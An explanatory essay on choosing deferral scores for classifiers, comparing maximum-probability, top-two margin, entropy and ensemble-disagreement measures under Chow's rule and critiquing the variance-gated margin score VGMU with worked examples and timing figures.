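# Is the margin between the top two classes enough to decide when to defer a prediction to a human?

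## What a deferral score reads from a classifier's output

A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, such as the digits 0 to 9 for a scanned numeral or a list of diagnoses for a photograph of a skin lesion. Most modern classifiers give every class a probability and predict the class with the highest one. Where errors have serious consequences, an organisation may prefer to let the model handle the easy cases and defer the rest, which means passing them to a human instead of acting on the model's prediction. Much of the research on deferral uses other names for it, mainly selective classification and classification with a reject option.

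The usual rule gives each case a deferral score, with higher scores for cases that should go to a human sooner, and defers the cases that score above a threshold. Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2025), in *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve*, use a confidence score instead, so the system returns a prediction when confidence reaches the threshold and abstains otherwise. The share of cases the model keeps is its coverage, and the error rate on those cases is its selective risk. Deferring more cases lowers coverage and usually selective risk too, a trade-off that researchers plot as a risk-coverage curve. Cattelan and Silva (2023), in *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*, point out that deferred cases can go wherever they would have gone without the model, such as to a human specialist. If the specialist has time for one case in ten, only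 the order of the scores matters, so doubling every score or taking logarithms would defer the same cases.

Researchers disagree about how much of the classifier's output a deferral score should use. Gillis, Xu and Trappenberg (2026) argue in *Variance-Gated Ensembles* that "uncertainty about distant classes is irrelevant" to the choice between trusting a prediction and deferring it, and that what matters is whether the model can reliably distinguish its best guess from the runner-up. Their score combines the gap between those two classes with the disagreement of several models about them. The opposing view is that the probabilities of the other classes can contain information the decision needs. Suppose a model gives a lesion a 90% probability of being a harmless mole, 6% of being another harmless growth and 3% of being melanoma. The gap between the top two classes is large, but a dermatologist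 may still want to see the patient because of the 3%.

Gillis and colleagues concede part of this. Late in their paper, they call the restriction to two classes inappropriate wherever relevant information lies outside the margin between the top two. One of their examples is a decision whose penalty depends on which class the error involves. The remaining disagreement is about how common such cases are and how an operator would recognise one.

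### The basic scores

Take a single set of probabilities p over C classes, and write p₁ for the largest and p₂ for the second largest. The maximum-probability score is 1 − p₁. The top-two margin is p₁ − p₂; a small margin marks a hard case, so an operator who uses it for deferral starts from the smallest values. Predictive entropy takes in every class:

H(p) = −Σ p(c) ln p(c)

The entropy of the predicted class probabilities is zero when one class has all the probability and reaches its maximum, ln C, when all C classes are equally likely. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

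The margin can also be computed from logits, the raw numbers that a neural network produces before softmax turns them into probabilities. Softmax exponentiates each logit and divides by the sum of the exponentials, so the difference between the top two logits equals ln(p₁/p₂) and depends only on the ratio of the top two probabilities. The probability margin also depends on the total probability of the tail classes, meaning all those below the top two, but not on how that total is divided among them. For example, if the top two probabilities have a ratio of four to one and the tail classes have zero probability, the top two are 0.8 and 0.2 and the margin is 0.6. If the tail classes have half of the total probability, the top two are 0.4 and 0.1 and the margin falls to 0.3.

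With two classes, p₂ = 1 − p₁, so the maximum-probability score, the margin and the entropy all rank cases by how close p₁ is to one half. Their rankings can differ when there are three or more classes.

The remaining scores need an ensemble: several models, or several random passes through one model, each with its own probabilities for the same case. Let the ensemble have M members, with pₘ for the probabilities of member m and p̄ for their average. An operator can apply all the scores above to p̄, but averaging hides disagreement. Two members that both give 50% to each of two classes have the same average as two members that are each certain of a different class. Mutual information separates these situations:

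MI = H(p̄) − (1/M) Σ H(pₘ)

It is zero for the first pair and ln 2, about 0.69 nats, for the second. The formula subtracts the members' average entropy from the entropy of their average prediction, which leaves only the spread due to disagreement.

Pairwise scores compare the members directly. Their building block is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution r lies from another, p:

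KL(p ‖ r) = Σ p(c) ln (p(c) / r(c))

Pairwise Kullback-Leibler divergence is the average of KL(pᵢ ‖ pⱼ) over all M(M − 1) ordered pairs of different members. It has no upper limit: a class to which one member gives some probability and another gives almost none can push it very high, even when that class is improbable on average. The Jensen-Shannon divergence tames this by comparing both distributions with their midpoint m = (p + r)/2:

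JS(p, r) = ½ KL(p ‖ m) + ½ KL(r ‖ m)

It cannot exceed ln 2. Both pairwise scores require a lot of computation in large ensembles because the number of pairs grows with the square of M, whereas the computation for mutual information grows only in proportion to M.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

The reason for measuring disagreement separately is an old distinction between two sources of uncertainty, which *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) illustrates with two examples. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the case itself. Nobody can say whether a fair coin will land heads or tails, and studying more tosses will not help. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, and more data could reduce it. Someone who speaks no Swahili may be just as unsure whether *kichwa* means "head" or "tail", but can look it up.

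In an ensemble, researchers usually treat the members' average entropy as aleatoric uncertainty and mutual information as epistemic uncertainty. If every member gives 50% to heads, the uncertainty seems to come from the coin. If the members give confident but contradictory answers, the models have not learned enough. This split is approximate because, as Gillis and colleagues note, a finite ensemble introduces sampling error, and neither separately trained networks nor random passes through one network are true draws from the range of models that the data support. The split also depends on the information available. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show two classes that overlap on one measured feature but separate cleanly when a second is added. A doctor who can examine the patient as well as the photograph has this kind of additional information, so a case may still be worth sending to a human even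 if no number of further photographs would remove the model's uncertainty.

Entropy is only one way to make the split. Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*, derive a family of splits from proper scoring rules, which are penalties that are lowest on average when a forecaster reports honest probabilities. The logarithmic penalty yields entropy and mutual information. The zero-one loss, which counts a wrong prediction as 1 and a right one as 0, yields the maximum-probability score as the total. Its epistemic part is the average, across ensemble members, of the highest probability a member gives to any class minus the probability that member gives to the class the ensemble predicts. This part is zero whenever every member favours the ensemble's choice, however much the members differ about the rest.

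### One small ensemble

If two members assign probabilities of (0.70, 0.20, 0.05, 0.05) and (0.90, 0.04, 0.03, 0.03) to four classes, their average is (0.80, 0.12, 0.04, 0.04).

| Score | Value | What enters the calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum-probability score | 0.20 | Top class of the average |
| Top-two margin | 0.68 | Top two classes of the average |
| Predictive entropy | 0.690 nats | All classes of the average |
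| Mutual information | 0.038 nats | All classes of each member |
| Pairwise Kullback-Leibler divergence | 0.164 nats | All classes of each member |
| Pairwise Jensen-Shannon divergence | 0.038 nats | All classes of each member |
| Epistemic part under zero-one loss | 0 | Each member's top class and the ensemble's choice |

The margin of 0.68 and the entropy of 0.69 are close only by coincidence, since a higher margin means a safer case and a higher entropy means a more doubtful one. The mutual information is 0.0379, which is the ensemble's entropy of 0.6905 minus 0.6526, the average of the members' entropies (0.871 and 0.434). The Jensen-Shannon figure is the same because, with two members, their midpoint is the ensemble average. The Kullback-Leibler figure is the average of 0.197 in one direction and 0.131 in the other. The zero-one disagreement is zero because both members pick the first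 class.

The two tail classes hold 8% of the average probability but supply 37% of the entropy. They supply only about 7% of the mutual information. More than three quarters of the mutual information comes from the runner-up, to which one member assigns 0.20 and the other 0.04. A high score computed over all classes therefore doesn't prove that there is a problem in the tail classes, and an operator has to break the score down by class to find out.

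Now suppose there are 100 classes instead of four, with the same 8% spread evenly over 98 of them. The margin stays at 0.68 and the maximum-probability score at 0.20, but the entropy rises from 0.69 to about 1.00 nats. If the probabilities are accurate, the predicted class is exactly as likely to be right as before, yet deferring by entropy would move this case up the queue.

### Where margin scores came from

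In neural networks, comparing the top class with the runner-up began with a system for reading US mail. *Neural Network Recognizer for Hand-Written Zip Code Digits*, by Denker, Gardner and colleagues, describes a digit recogniser built in the late 1980s that based its confidence on the activation of the most active output compared with that of the runner-up. The team had it reject some digits to minimise the cost of the whole operation, because having the post office find the destination by other means was costly, but much less so than sending the envelope to the wrong place. The recogniser misclassified about 6% of digits when it rejected none, and rejecting 14% reduced the error rate on the rest to 1%.

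Cattelan and Silva write that the first practical use of the logit margin in selective classification "seems to be" in a paper from the same laboratory a year later, *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network* by Le Cun, Boser and colleagues. Its rule combined the margin with two other conditions. It accepted a digit only if the most active output exceeded one threshold, the second most active stayed below another, and the difference between them exceeded a third. The outputs were activity levels with a target of +1 for the right digit and −1 for the others. Unlike probabilities, they did not have to add up to one, so two outputs could both be high or both be low. On handwritten digits the rule reached a 1% error rate with 9% rejected. The improvement on the earlier 14% is weak evidence for the rule, because the network had changed too. The team also chose the thresholds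 on the same test digits it used to report the result, which makes the result look better than it is.

Much of the current standing of the top-two margin on probabilities comes from its use in active learning, where an algorithm picks unlabelled images, a person labels them, and the model trains again with the new labels included. In *Multi-Class Active Learning for Image Classification*, Joshi, Porikli and Papanikolopoulos (2009) wanted to train image classifiers with fewer labelled examples. They first tried picking the images with the highest entropy, but objected that "unimportant classes" swayed the result. In their ten-class example, an image for which the classifier gives two classes similar probabilities has an entropy of 1.34. Another image has one class clearly ahead, but small probabilities scattered over the rest raise its entropy to 1.69. They proposed best-versus-second-best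 instead, which picks the image with the smallest top-two margin.

The argument assumes that a class with a low probability is almost never the true one. Joshi and colleagues say this holds only once the training set is large enough. Some of their experiments began with as few as two examples in a 100-class problem, and the probabilities were so unreliable at first that picking images at random worked about as well as using them.

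Their second argument applies only to active learning. Their classifier combined many smaller ones, each separating one pair of classes. Labeling an image that falls between the two leading classes is likely to shift the boundary between them, and so improve later predictions. In deferral, the human's answer replaces one prediction without changing the model.

The same case can therefore differ in value for active learning and for deferral. A numeral that could be a 4 or a 9 is a poor choice for labelling, because its label won't make the next such numeral any less ambiguous. It may be an excellent choice for deferral if the reviewer can see the rest of the envelope. An active learner that passes over a useful image loses some speed and will probably meet a similar one later, whereas a deferral system that fails to defer a wrong prediction acts on it. Experiments by Hofman and colleagues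 support the distinction. The epistemic part of the uncertainty under zero-one loss consistently did best in active learning, but the best score for deciding which predictions to withhold was the total uncertainty built from the same loss that measured the errors.

Gillis and colleagues cite best-versus-second-best in support of using only the top two classes for deferral. The formula can be used for deferral, but the argument about moving boundaries doesn't apply there. The argument about unimportant classes needs an extra premise, because a class is unimportant in labelling if it is improbable, while in deferral missing it must also do little harm.

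## Which score is right when every error costs the same

Which cases should go to a human depends on what errors and reviews cost. The simplest assumption is that every wrong prediction costs the same, whichever classes it confuses. If an error costs 1 and a review costs c, then c = 0.05 means twenty reviews cost as much as one error. If the model's probabilities are also correct, so that a class given 70% has a 70% chance of being the true one, then the best score is provably the top class's probability, rather than the margin or the entropy.

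### Chow's rule

Predicting class k is a mistake whenever the true class is a different one, which happens with probability 1 − p(k). That probability is also the expected cost of the prediction, since an error costs 1. The cheapest prediction is therefore the most likely class, at an expected cost of 1 − p₁. A review costs c, so the operator should defer when

1 − p₁ > c

and keep the case when 1 − p₁ is smaller. If the two are equal, it makes no difference. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described the best rejection rule for pattern recognition systems, and researchers now call it Chow's rule. The left-hand side is the maximum-probability score. With c = 0.05, the model keeps only the cases in which its top class has at least 95%. The top class out of K never has less than 1/K, so a review that costs more than (K − 1)/K of an error is never worth paying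 for. With two classes, that limit is half an error.

Many organisations cannot put a figure on c. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, point out that this is difficult when errors and reviews come in different units, such as harm to patients and hours of staff time. An organisation can instead set a maximum error rate for the kept cases and keep as many as it can, or set a minimum coverage and make the error rate as low as possible. Franc and his co-authors prove that both problems have the same kind of solution as the problem with a known c, which is to rank the cases by expected cost and defer those above a threshold that depends on the problem.

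Suppose there are five equally common types of case, with error probabilities of 1%, 2%, 4%, 10% and 30%. If a review costs 5% as much as an error, the operator should defer the 10% and 30% types. If the organisation instead wants an error rate of at most 5% on the kept cases, the operator can keep the 10% type, because the first four types average 4.25%. The operator can also keep about one in eight of the 30% cases, chosen at random, before the average reaches 5%. If the reviewers can take exactly a fifth of all cases, they should review only the 30% type.

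Ranking cases by their probability of error is optimal because any other ranking can be improved by swapping a kept case with a deferred one. If the operator keeps a case with a 30% chance of error and defers one with a 10% chance, swapping them removes 0.2 expected errors without adding reviews. No swap can reduce expected errors only when every deferred case is at least as likely to be wrong as every kept one. Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv (2018), in *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers*, define an optimal confidence score as one that ranks cases by their probability of error.

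An optimal score in this sense still lets errors through, since a prediction whose true probability of being right is 95% is wrong one time in twenty. Geifman and his co-authors plot the gap between a real score and perfect hindsight for a network that sorts small photographs into 100 classes. The network misclassified about 29% of the test images, but only about 6% of the half with the highest top probabilities. Someone who knew the answers could have deferred only the misclassified 29% and kept the other 71% without error. No score computed from probabilities can guarantee that, because probabilities don't determine how an ambiguous case turns out.

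If the probabilities are correct, you can also calculate the error rate from the deferral rates alone, as Chow showed. Suppose raising the threshold on 1 − p₁ from 0.10 to 0.12 lets the model keep an extra 5% of all cases. Each has an error probability between 10% and 12%, so together they add errors equal to 0.5% to 0.6% of all cases. Adding up the errors from each such step, from zero to the chosen threshold, gives the total error rate without checking any labels.

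### Where the margin and the entropy go wrong

With two classes, all three scores rank the cases identically, so any of them will do. The margin is 2p₁ − 1, so the error probability is exactly (1 − m)/2, where m is the margin. The entropy also falls steadily as the margin grows. For small margins it is close to ln 2 − m²/2, an approximation that appears in *Semi-Supervised Mixture Models under the Concept of Missing at Radom* (2026). At a margin of 0.5 the formula gives 0.568 nats and the true value is 0.562. The approximation is poor for margins near 1. At a margin of exactly 1, it gives 0.19 nats and the true entropy is zero.

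With three or more classes, the tail classes enter. Let t be their total probability. The top two then add up to 1 − t and differ by m, which gives

1 − p₁ = (1 − m + t)/2

The error probability depends on the margin m and the tail total t. Ranking by margin ignores t except through its effect on m. Entropy includes the tail but also depends on how the probability is divided among the classes, which has no effect on the chance of error. Four cases from an eleven-class classifier show both faults. Any class not listed has zero probability.

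| Probabilities | Chance of error | Margin | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.49, 0.01 | 50% | 0.01 | 0.74 |
| 0.40, and 0.10 for each of six classes | 60% | 0.30 | 1.75 |
| 0.60, 0.40 | 40% | 0.20 | 0.67 |
| 0.70, and 0.03 for each of ten classes | 30% | 0.67 | 1.30 |

The margin ranks the 50% and 40% predictions in the wrong order. It ranks the 50% prediction as riskier because its top two classes are nearly tied, at 0.50 and 0.49, and the 40% prediction as safer because no single rival comes close. But the 40% prediction has six weak rivals with a combined probability of 0.60, and it is wrong if any of them is the correct class. If there are a thousand cases of each kind and time to review a thousand, deferring by the margin leaves 600 expected errors, while deferring by 1 − p₁ leaves 500. Entropy also ranks this pair correctly.

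Entropy ranks the 60% and 70% predictions in the wrong order. The 70% prediction has nearly twice the entropy because its remaining 30% is split among ten classes, whereas the 60% prediction has only one rival. With a thousand of each and capacity for a thousand reviews, entropy defers the 70% predictions and leaves 400 expected errors, while the margin defers the 60% predictions and leaves 300. The complaint by Joshi and colleagues that unimportant classes inflate the entropy therefore holds for deferral too, as long as all errors are equally serious. But the margin, their remedy, overcorrects because it ignores the total probability of the classes below the top two as well as how that probability is divided.

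These mistakes can occur only when classes below the top two have some probability. Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Proper Scoring Rules*, note that scores may barely differ when a dataset's uncertainty is limited to a few classes, as in the ten-class image collection CIFAR-10. A photograph that could be a cat or a dog, and almost certainly nothing else, is close to a two-class problem.

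### How far the margin can mislead

The formula for the error probability also sets limits on the damage. For a given margin m, the error probability is lowest when the tail is empty, so that t = 0. It is highest when every tail class is as likely as the runner-up. In that situation each of the other K − 1 classes has probability p₁ − m, and since all the probabilities add up to one,

p₁ + (K − 1)(p₁ − m) = 1

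Solving for p₁ and subtracting it from one gives the upper limit, so that

(1 − m)/2 ≤ 1 − p₁ ≤ (K − 1)(1 − m)/K

The upper limit on the chance of error is 2(K − 1)/K times the lower limit. This factor is 1 for two classes, 1.33 for three, 1.8 for ten and 1.98 for a hundred, and it never reaches 2. With ten classes and a margin of 0.90, the chance of error is between 5% and 9%. It is 5% when the top class has a probability of 95% and one other class has the remaining 5%, and 9% when the top class has 91% and the other nine have 1% each.

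The margin can therefore put two cases in the wrong order only if their error probabilities differ by a factor of less than two. For a fixed number of reviews, the margin rule also leaves less than twice the expected errors of Chow's rule, the best possible rule, unless both leave none. The margin rule keeps the cases with the largest margins, which minimizes the sum of 1 − m over the kept cases, and its expected errors are at most (K − 1)/K of that sum. Chow's rule may keep different cases, but their sum is at least as large, and its expected errors are at least half of it.

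If an operator knows c, the limits divide the cases into three bands. When the margin is below 1 − 2c, the chance of error exceeds c and the case should go to a human. When it is at least 1 − cK/(K − 1), the chance of error is no more than c and the model should keep the case. The tail classes affect the decision only between those two values. With ten classes and c = 0.05, this middle band runs from 0.90 to about 0.944. The operator can count how many cases fall inside it. If few do, switching from the margin to the maximum-probability score will change few decisions. If many do, the operator can switch without extra computation, since p₁ is already available wherever the margin is.

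Deferring by entropy has no such limit on its mistakes. Suppose a classifier with 1,000 classes gives its top class 93% and divides the other 7% evenly among the remaining 999. The entropy is 0.74 nats, higher than the 0.69 nats of an even split between two classes. The 93% prediction would therefore go to a human before the even split, although the even split is seven times as likely to be wrong. With enough classes, that factor can be arbitrarily large. If the margin and the entropy were the only options, and every error were equally bad, this would be a strong reason to prefer the margin.

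Entropy would be the right score for a different loss. In their 2025 paper, Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier prove that the expected loss on the kept predictions, averaged over all deferral rates, is lowest when cases are ranked by their expected loss. The right score is therefore the expected value of whichever loss matters to the operator. If that loss counts errors, the score is 1 − p₁. If it is the logarithmic loss, which is −ln p(y) when y is the true class, the score is the entropy. Logarithmic loss could suit a forecaster whose clients use all the probabilities, but it is a strange choice for a system that acts on one predicted class. In the paper's test on forest-cover predictions from a random forest, an ensemble of decision trees, the choice of score mattered most when the loss counted errors.

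### Why disagreement drops out

So far there has been only one set of probabilities. An ensemble has several, and an operator who doesn't know which member to believe can treat each of the M members as equally likely to be right. If member m is right, predicting class k fails with probability 1 − pₘ(k). The overall chance of failure is the average of these:

(1/M) Σ (1 − pₘ(k)) = 1 − p̄(k)

Only the mean of the members' probabilities, p̄, remains. Chow's rule then defers when one minus the largest mean probability exceeds c. The rule does not use mutual information, pairwise divergence or the members' variance.

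This contradicts a claim that Gillis and colleagues use to motivate their score. They call a 90% prediction trustworthy when the ensemble members agree, and untrustworthy when the members vary widely at the boundary between classes. An ensemble whose ten members all give a class 90% has the same mean as one in which five members give it 99% and five give it 81%. If that mean is correct, ten in every hundred such predictions are wrong whether or not the members agree, so a review is worth the same in either ensemble.

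Their claim can still be true of real ensembles, but only because disagreement may be a sign that the mean is wrong. A mean can be right overall but wrong for identifiable groups of cases. For example, predictions given a probability of 90% might be right 90% of the time overall, but 95% of the time when the members agree and 80% when they disagree, with agreement twice as common. Someone who checked only the overall figure would find nothing to correct. Yet the cases with disagreement are four times as likely to be wrong, so an operator should defer them sooner. Chow's rule requires probabilities that are correct within each group, so these cases should have had a probability of 80%. Whether disagreement identifies such groups is an empirical question, and the answer may vary between ensembles.

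Disagreement also matters if the organisation wants to find the cases where the model falls short of what is achievable, rather than to minimise errors. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the risk of a prediction from its regret, which is the part of the risk that the best possible predictor would have avoided. Suppose a smudged numeral has a 35% chance of being a 1, 33% of being a 4 and 32% of being a 9, and the model reads it as a 1. The risk is 65%, but the regret is zero because no other reading would do better. Another numeral has a 55% chance of being a 3 and a 45% chance of being an 8, and the model reads it as an 8. The risk is 55%, but the regret is ten percentage points because reading it as a 3 would carry a risk of only 45%. The operator should defer the smudged numeral first to minimise errors, but should start with the other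 one to find where the model could do better.

Mutual information belongs to the second of these goals, since it estimates the regret under the logarithmic penalty. Paplhám and colleagues show how the goals connect. If an organisation sets limits on both the risk and the regret of the cases it keeps, the best score is

(1 − λ)A + λE

where A is the true aleatoric part of the risk, E is the regret and λ lies between ½ and 1. At λ = ½ both parts count equally, and the ranking is the same as under Chow's rule. At λ = 1 only the regret counts. An operator who wants fewer errors and defers by mutual information alone has in effect set λ to 1, and will keep ambiguous cases on which all the members agree that they cannot tell. In tests of fourteen methods on images that many people had labelled, the paper found that the ranking of the methods changed with the task, so a good result at finding regret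 is not enough to recommend a method for reducing errors.

### What the rule takes for granted

Assuming that a classifier's probabilities are correct is demanding, but a fixed review cost c makes it less so. With two classes and c = 0.2, an operator only needs to know whether one class has a probability above 80%. As *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out, the decision is the same whether the true probability is 88% or 96%. An operator with a fixed number of reviews needs more than this, because the cases near the cut-off must be ranked correctly. Real classifiers often get even the ranking wrong, and an operator can discover this only by comparing scores on held-out cases.

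We could combine the tail classes into a single total because every error cost the same. In the mole example, a 3% chance of melanoma counted the same as a 3% chance of a harmless freckle. When costs differ, the expected cost of a prediction depends on which classes share the remaining probability, and neither p₁ nor the margin contains that information.

The rule also assumes that the reviewer is equally accurate on every case. If the reviewer makes a mistake on a fraction r of cases, and each mistake costs 1, deferral costs c + r instead of c. This changes the threshold but not the order in which cases are ranked for deferral. The order can change when the reviewer's accuracy varies from case to case. For example, a photograph too blurred for the model may be just as unreadable to the dermatologist, so the case the model is most likely to get wrong can be the one where a review helps least.

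## Computing a top-two margin score that includes ensemble disagreement

Chow's rule uses only an ensemble's average prediction, but disagreement between the members may indicate that this average is wrong. Variance-gated margin uncertainty (VGMU) is an attempt to use that disagreement, measured only on the top two classes. Gillis, Xu and Trappenberg (2025) proposed the formula under a slightly different name in *Uncertainty Estimation using Variance-Gated Distributions*. They released a preprint with fuller tests in February 2026, and Gillis and colleagues then published a revised version in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*.

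### The formula

The calculation starts with the average of the members' probabilities. The two classes with the highest averages, p̄₁ and p̄₂, go forward. For each of them, the standard deviation measures how far the M members spread around the average:

s = √( Σ (pₘ − p̄)² / (M − 1) )

Dividing the margin by the sum of the two standard deviations gives a signal-to-noise ratio:

R = (p̄₁ − p̄₂) / (s₁ + s₂)

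A constant of about 10⁻⁸ in the denominator prevents division by zero when the members agree exactly. R is high when the top class's lead is large compared with the members' disagreement.

An operator could defer on R alone. Keeping only the cases with R above some number k means that the top class must still lead after losing k standard deviations while the runner-up gains k. But R can be high for a very doubtful prediction. If the top two classes have probabilities of 0.41 and 0.39 and each standard deviation is 0.001, R is 10, because the members are nearly unanimous about a near tie. Gillis and colleagues therefore turn R into a gate, a number between 0 and 1, and multiply the top probability by it:

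g = 1 − e^(−R)

VGMU = 1 − g p̄₁

In the near tie, the gate is almost 1 and VGMU is 0.59, a high score that sends the case to a human early. For the two-member ensemble in the earlier table, with average probabilities of (0.80, 0.12, 0.04, 0.04), the two standard deviations are 0.141 and 0.113. The margin of 0.68 then gives R = 2.67, a gate of 0.931 and a VGMU of 0.255. The maximum-probability score for the same ensemble is 0.20. Rearranging the formula explains the difference:

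VGMU = (1 − p̄₁) + p̄₁ e^(−R)

VGMU is the maximum-probability score plus a penalty, and the penalty shrinks quickly as R grows. It is 37% of p̄₁ at R = 1, 5% at R = 3 and 0.7% at R = 5. When the members agree closely and the margin is not near zero, R is large and VGMU becomes the maximum-probability score. The supplement to the 2026 paper has worked examples with three classes, to which the table adds the maximum-probability score:

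| Average probabilities | s₁ + s₂ | R | 1 − p̄₁ | VGMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | 0 | Very large | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.15 | 3.3 | 0.300 | 0.325 |
| 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.27 | 1.8 | 0.300 | 0.412 |
| 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.15 | 5.7 | 0.100 | 0.103 |
| 0.40, 0.35, 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.33 | 0.600 | 0.887 |

VGMU can change abruptly near a tie. If every member gives 0.500 to each of two classes, R is zero and VGMU is 1, its maximum. If every member gives them 0.501 and 0.499, VGMU is 0.499, although the prediction is almost exactly as likely to be wrong. Real members rarely agree exactly, so in practice VGMU changes steeply near a tie instead of jumping.

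That slope can change which cases a human sees. The earlier prediction with probabilities of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01 has a 50% chance of error, and the one with 0.40 for the top class and 0.10 for each of six rivals has a 60% chance. The plain margin wrongly ranks the first as more uncertain. If s₁ + s₂ is 0.002 for both, their VGMU scores are 0.503 and 0.600, which is the correct order. If the sum is 0.02, which takes a standard deviation of only one percentage point per class, the scores are 0.803 and 0.600, and the order is wrong again.

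For confident predictions, however, the penalty for disagreement is mild. In the earlier ensemble, five members give the top class 99% and five give it 81%. If a single rival gets the rest, VGMU is 0.113, compared with 0.100 when all ten members give 90%, so an operator would treat the split ensemble like a unanimous one at 88.7%. The formula does not tie the size of this adjustment to how often such predictions are wrong. Gillis and colleagues chose the exponential gate because it is smooth, moves in the right direction with confidence and disagreement, and suits the training method they propose alongside the score. They accept that other gates may work differently.

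VGMU also depends on the tail more than its description suggests. Suppose one member gives the top two classes 0.60 and 0.30, and another gives them 0.40 and 0.10. Both put the first class ahead by 0.30, but the first leaves 0.10 for the tail and the second leaves 0.50. The two standard deviations add up to 0.28, R is 1.06 and VGMU is 0.67, well above the maximum-probability score of 0.50. Because each member's probabilities add up to one, members that disagree about the tail's total must also disagree about the top two. The only disagreement VGMU doesn't measure is about how to divide that total among the tail classes.

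### Relevance to the decision

Gillis and colleagues defend the restriction to two classes by arguing that distant classes have no bearing on whether to trust a prediction, that the restriction reduces computation, and that the resulting score agrees with other measures.

This is true if every error is equally serious and the average probabilities are correct, but under those conditions Chow's rule makes disagreement about the top two classes irrelevant too. If disagreement about the top two can reveal cases where the average is wrong, disagreement about the tail might do so too, since members who divide the tail differently may have learned different things about the image. Gillis and colleagues do not compare the error rates of cases with and without tail disagreement, so their experiments cannot show whether it does.

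Their description of deferral as a question about two classes also depends on the runner-up usually being the true class when the top class is wrong. On their hardest dataset, which has 100 classes, the top class was right only about half the time. They report accuracy only for the top class, so their results don't show whether the true class in the other cases was usually the runner-up or a class ranked lower.

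Gillis and colleagues also cite Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022) to support moving away from measures such as mutual information. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* criticizes mutual information as "more a measure of divergence or conflict than of ignorance". With two classes, a learner that knows nothing might consider every probability from 0 to 1 equally plausible for the first class, which gives a mutual information of 0.19 nats. A learner that considers only 0 and 1 plausible, and equally so, knows more because it has ruled out everything in between, yet its mutual information is 0.69 nats, the highest possible.

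This is a good reason not to equate mutual information with ignorance, but the example has no tail classes, so it doesn't help decide whether to drop them. VGMU does not solve the problem either. Both learners average 0.5 for each class, so both get a VGMU of 1. An ensemble whose members all give exactly 50% to each class also gets a VGMU of 1, although its mutual information is zero. VGMU therefore mixes ambiguity with disagreement. That may suit an operator who wants fewer errors, but it makes VGMU a poor measure of epistemic uncertainty alone.

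### Computing cost

To compare costs, Gillis and colleagues timed the scores on artificial ensemble outputs, using an RTX 4090 graphics card. The results are in microseconds per case:

| Members | Classes | VGMU | Mutual information | Pairwise Kullback-Leibler | Pairwise Jensen-Shannon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 19 | 75 |
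| 100 | 1,000 | 0.5 | 2.9 | 176 | 738 |

With 100 members and 1,000 classes, VGMU is more than 300 times as fast as pairwise Kullback-Leibler divergence and more than 1,300 times as fast as pairwise Jensen-Shannon divergence, but only about five times as fast as mutual information, which also covers every class. With ten members and 100 classes, VGMU has almost no speed advantage. The February preprint reported a 365-fold advantage over pairwise Kullback-Leibler divergence for an ensemble of that size, at 0.1 against 36.5 microseconds on a laptop. The advantage evidently depends heavily on hardware and implementation.

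The claim that VGMU needs no more computation as the ensemble grows holds only after the averages and standard deviations have been calculated. Calculating them requires a pass over every member and class, as mutual information does.

The 176 microseconds for pairwise Kullback-Leibler divergence are also largely avoidable. Malinin and Gales (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction*, introduced reverse mutual information, the average divergence of the ensemble's prediction from each member:

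RMI = (1/M) Σ KL(p̄ ‖ pₘ)

They pointed out that mutual information and reverse mutual information add up to the pairwise divergence. That sum includes each member's comparison with itself, which is always zero. Gillis and colleagues leave those comparisons out of their average, so their version is

Pairwise KL = (MI + RMI) × M/(M − 1)

In the two-member example, MI is 0.038 and RMI is 0.044. Their sum is 0.082, and doubling it gives the 0.164 in the earlier table. For 100 members, the shortcut needs 200 comparisons with the average instead of 9,900 comparisons between members. Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues (2023) prove the same identity in an appendix to *Introducing an Improved Information-Theoretic Measure of Predictive Uncertainty*, the paper from which Gillis and colleagues took the pairwise measure. The identity also appears in a recent survey, *Uncertainty quantification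 for trustworthy deep learning* (2026). The shortcut does not work for pairwise Jensen-Shannon divergence, because every pair has its own midpoint, so the comparison with 738 microseconds still holds.

How much these differences matter depends on how long the ensemble takes to run. Gillis and colleagues used a network called WideResNet-28-10 for colour photographs. It needs roughly five billion multiplications and as many additions for one tiny image, which would take at least about 130 microseconds at the graphics card's theoretical top speed. A hundred separate networks would need about 13,000 microseconds. Replacing mutual information with VGMU would save 2.4 microseconds, and even the slowest pairwise score, at 738 microseconds, would add less than 6%. If the members share most of one network, the shared part runs only once, so the slowest pairwise score could take several times as long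 as the prediction itself. Mutual information would still take little time.

A human review takes even longer. Over a million cases, the slowest score takes about 12 minutes to compute, mutual information takes three seconds, and VGMU takes half a second. Computing time is a good reason to avoid pairwise Jensen-Shannon divergence in large ensembles that must respond quickly, but it is a weak reason to ignore the tail, since mutual information includes the tail and takes little extra time.

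### Agreement with other scores

The experiments use four standard image collections: MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN (photographed house numbers), and CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (small colour photographs in 10 and 100 classes). Some ensembles use Monte Carlo dropout, which runs one network several times with random parts switched off. Others are last-layer ensembles, in which several output layers, or heads, share the rest of the network. Others combine these two methods, and deep ensembles consist of five separately trained networks. Gillis and colleagues ran each training three times with different random seeds.

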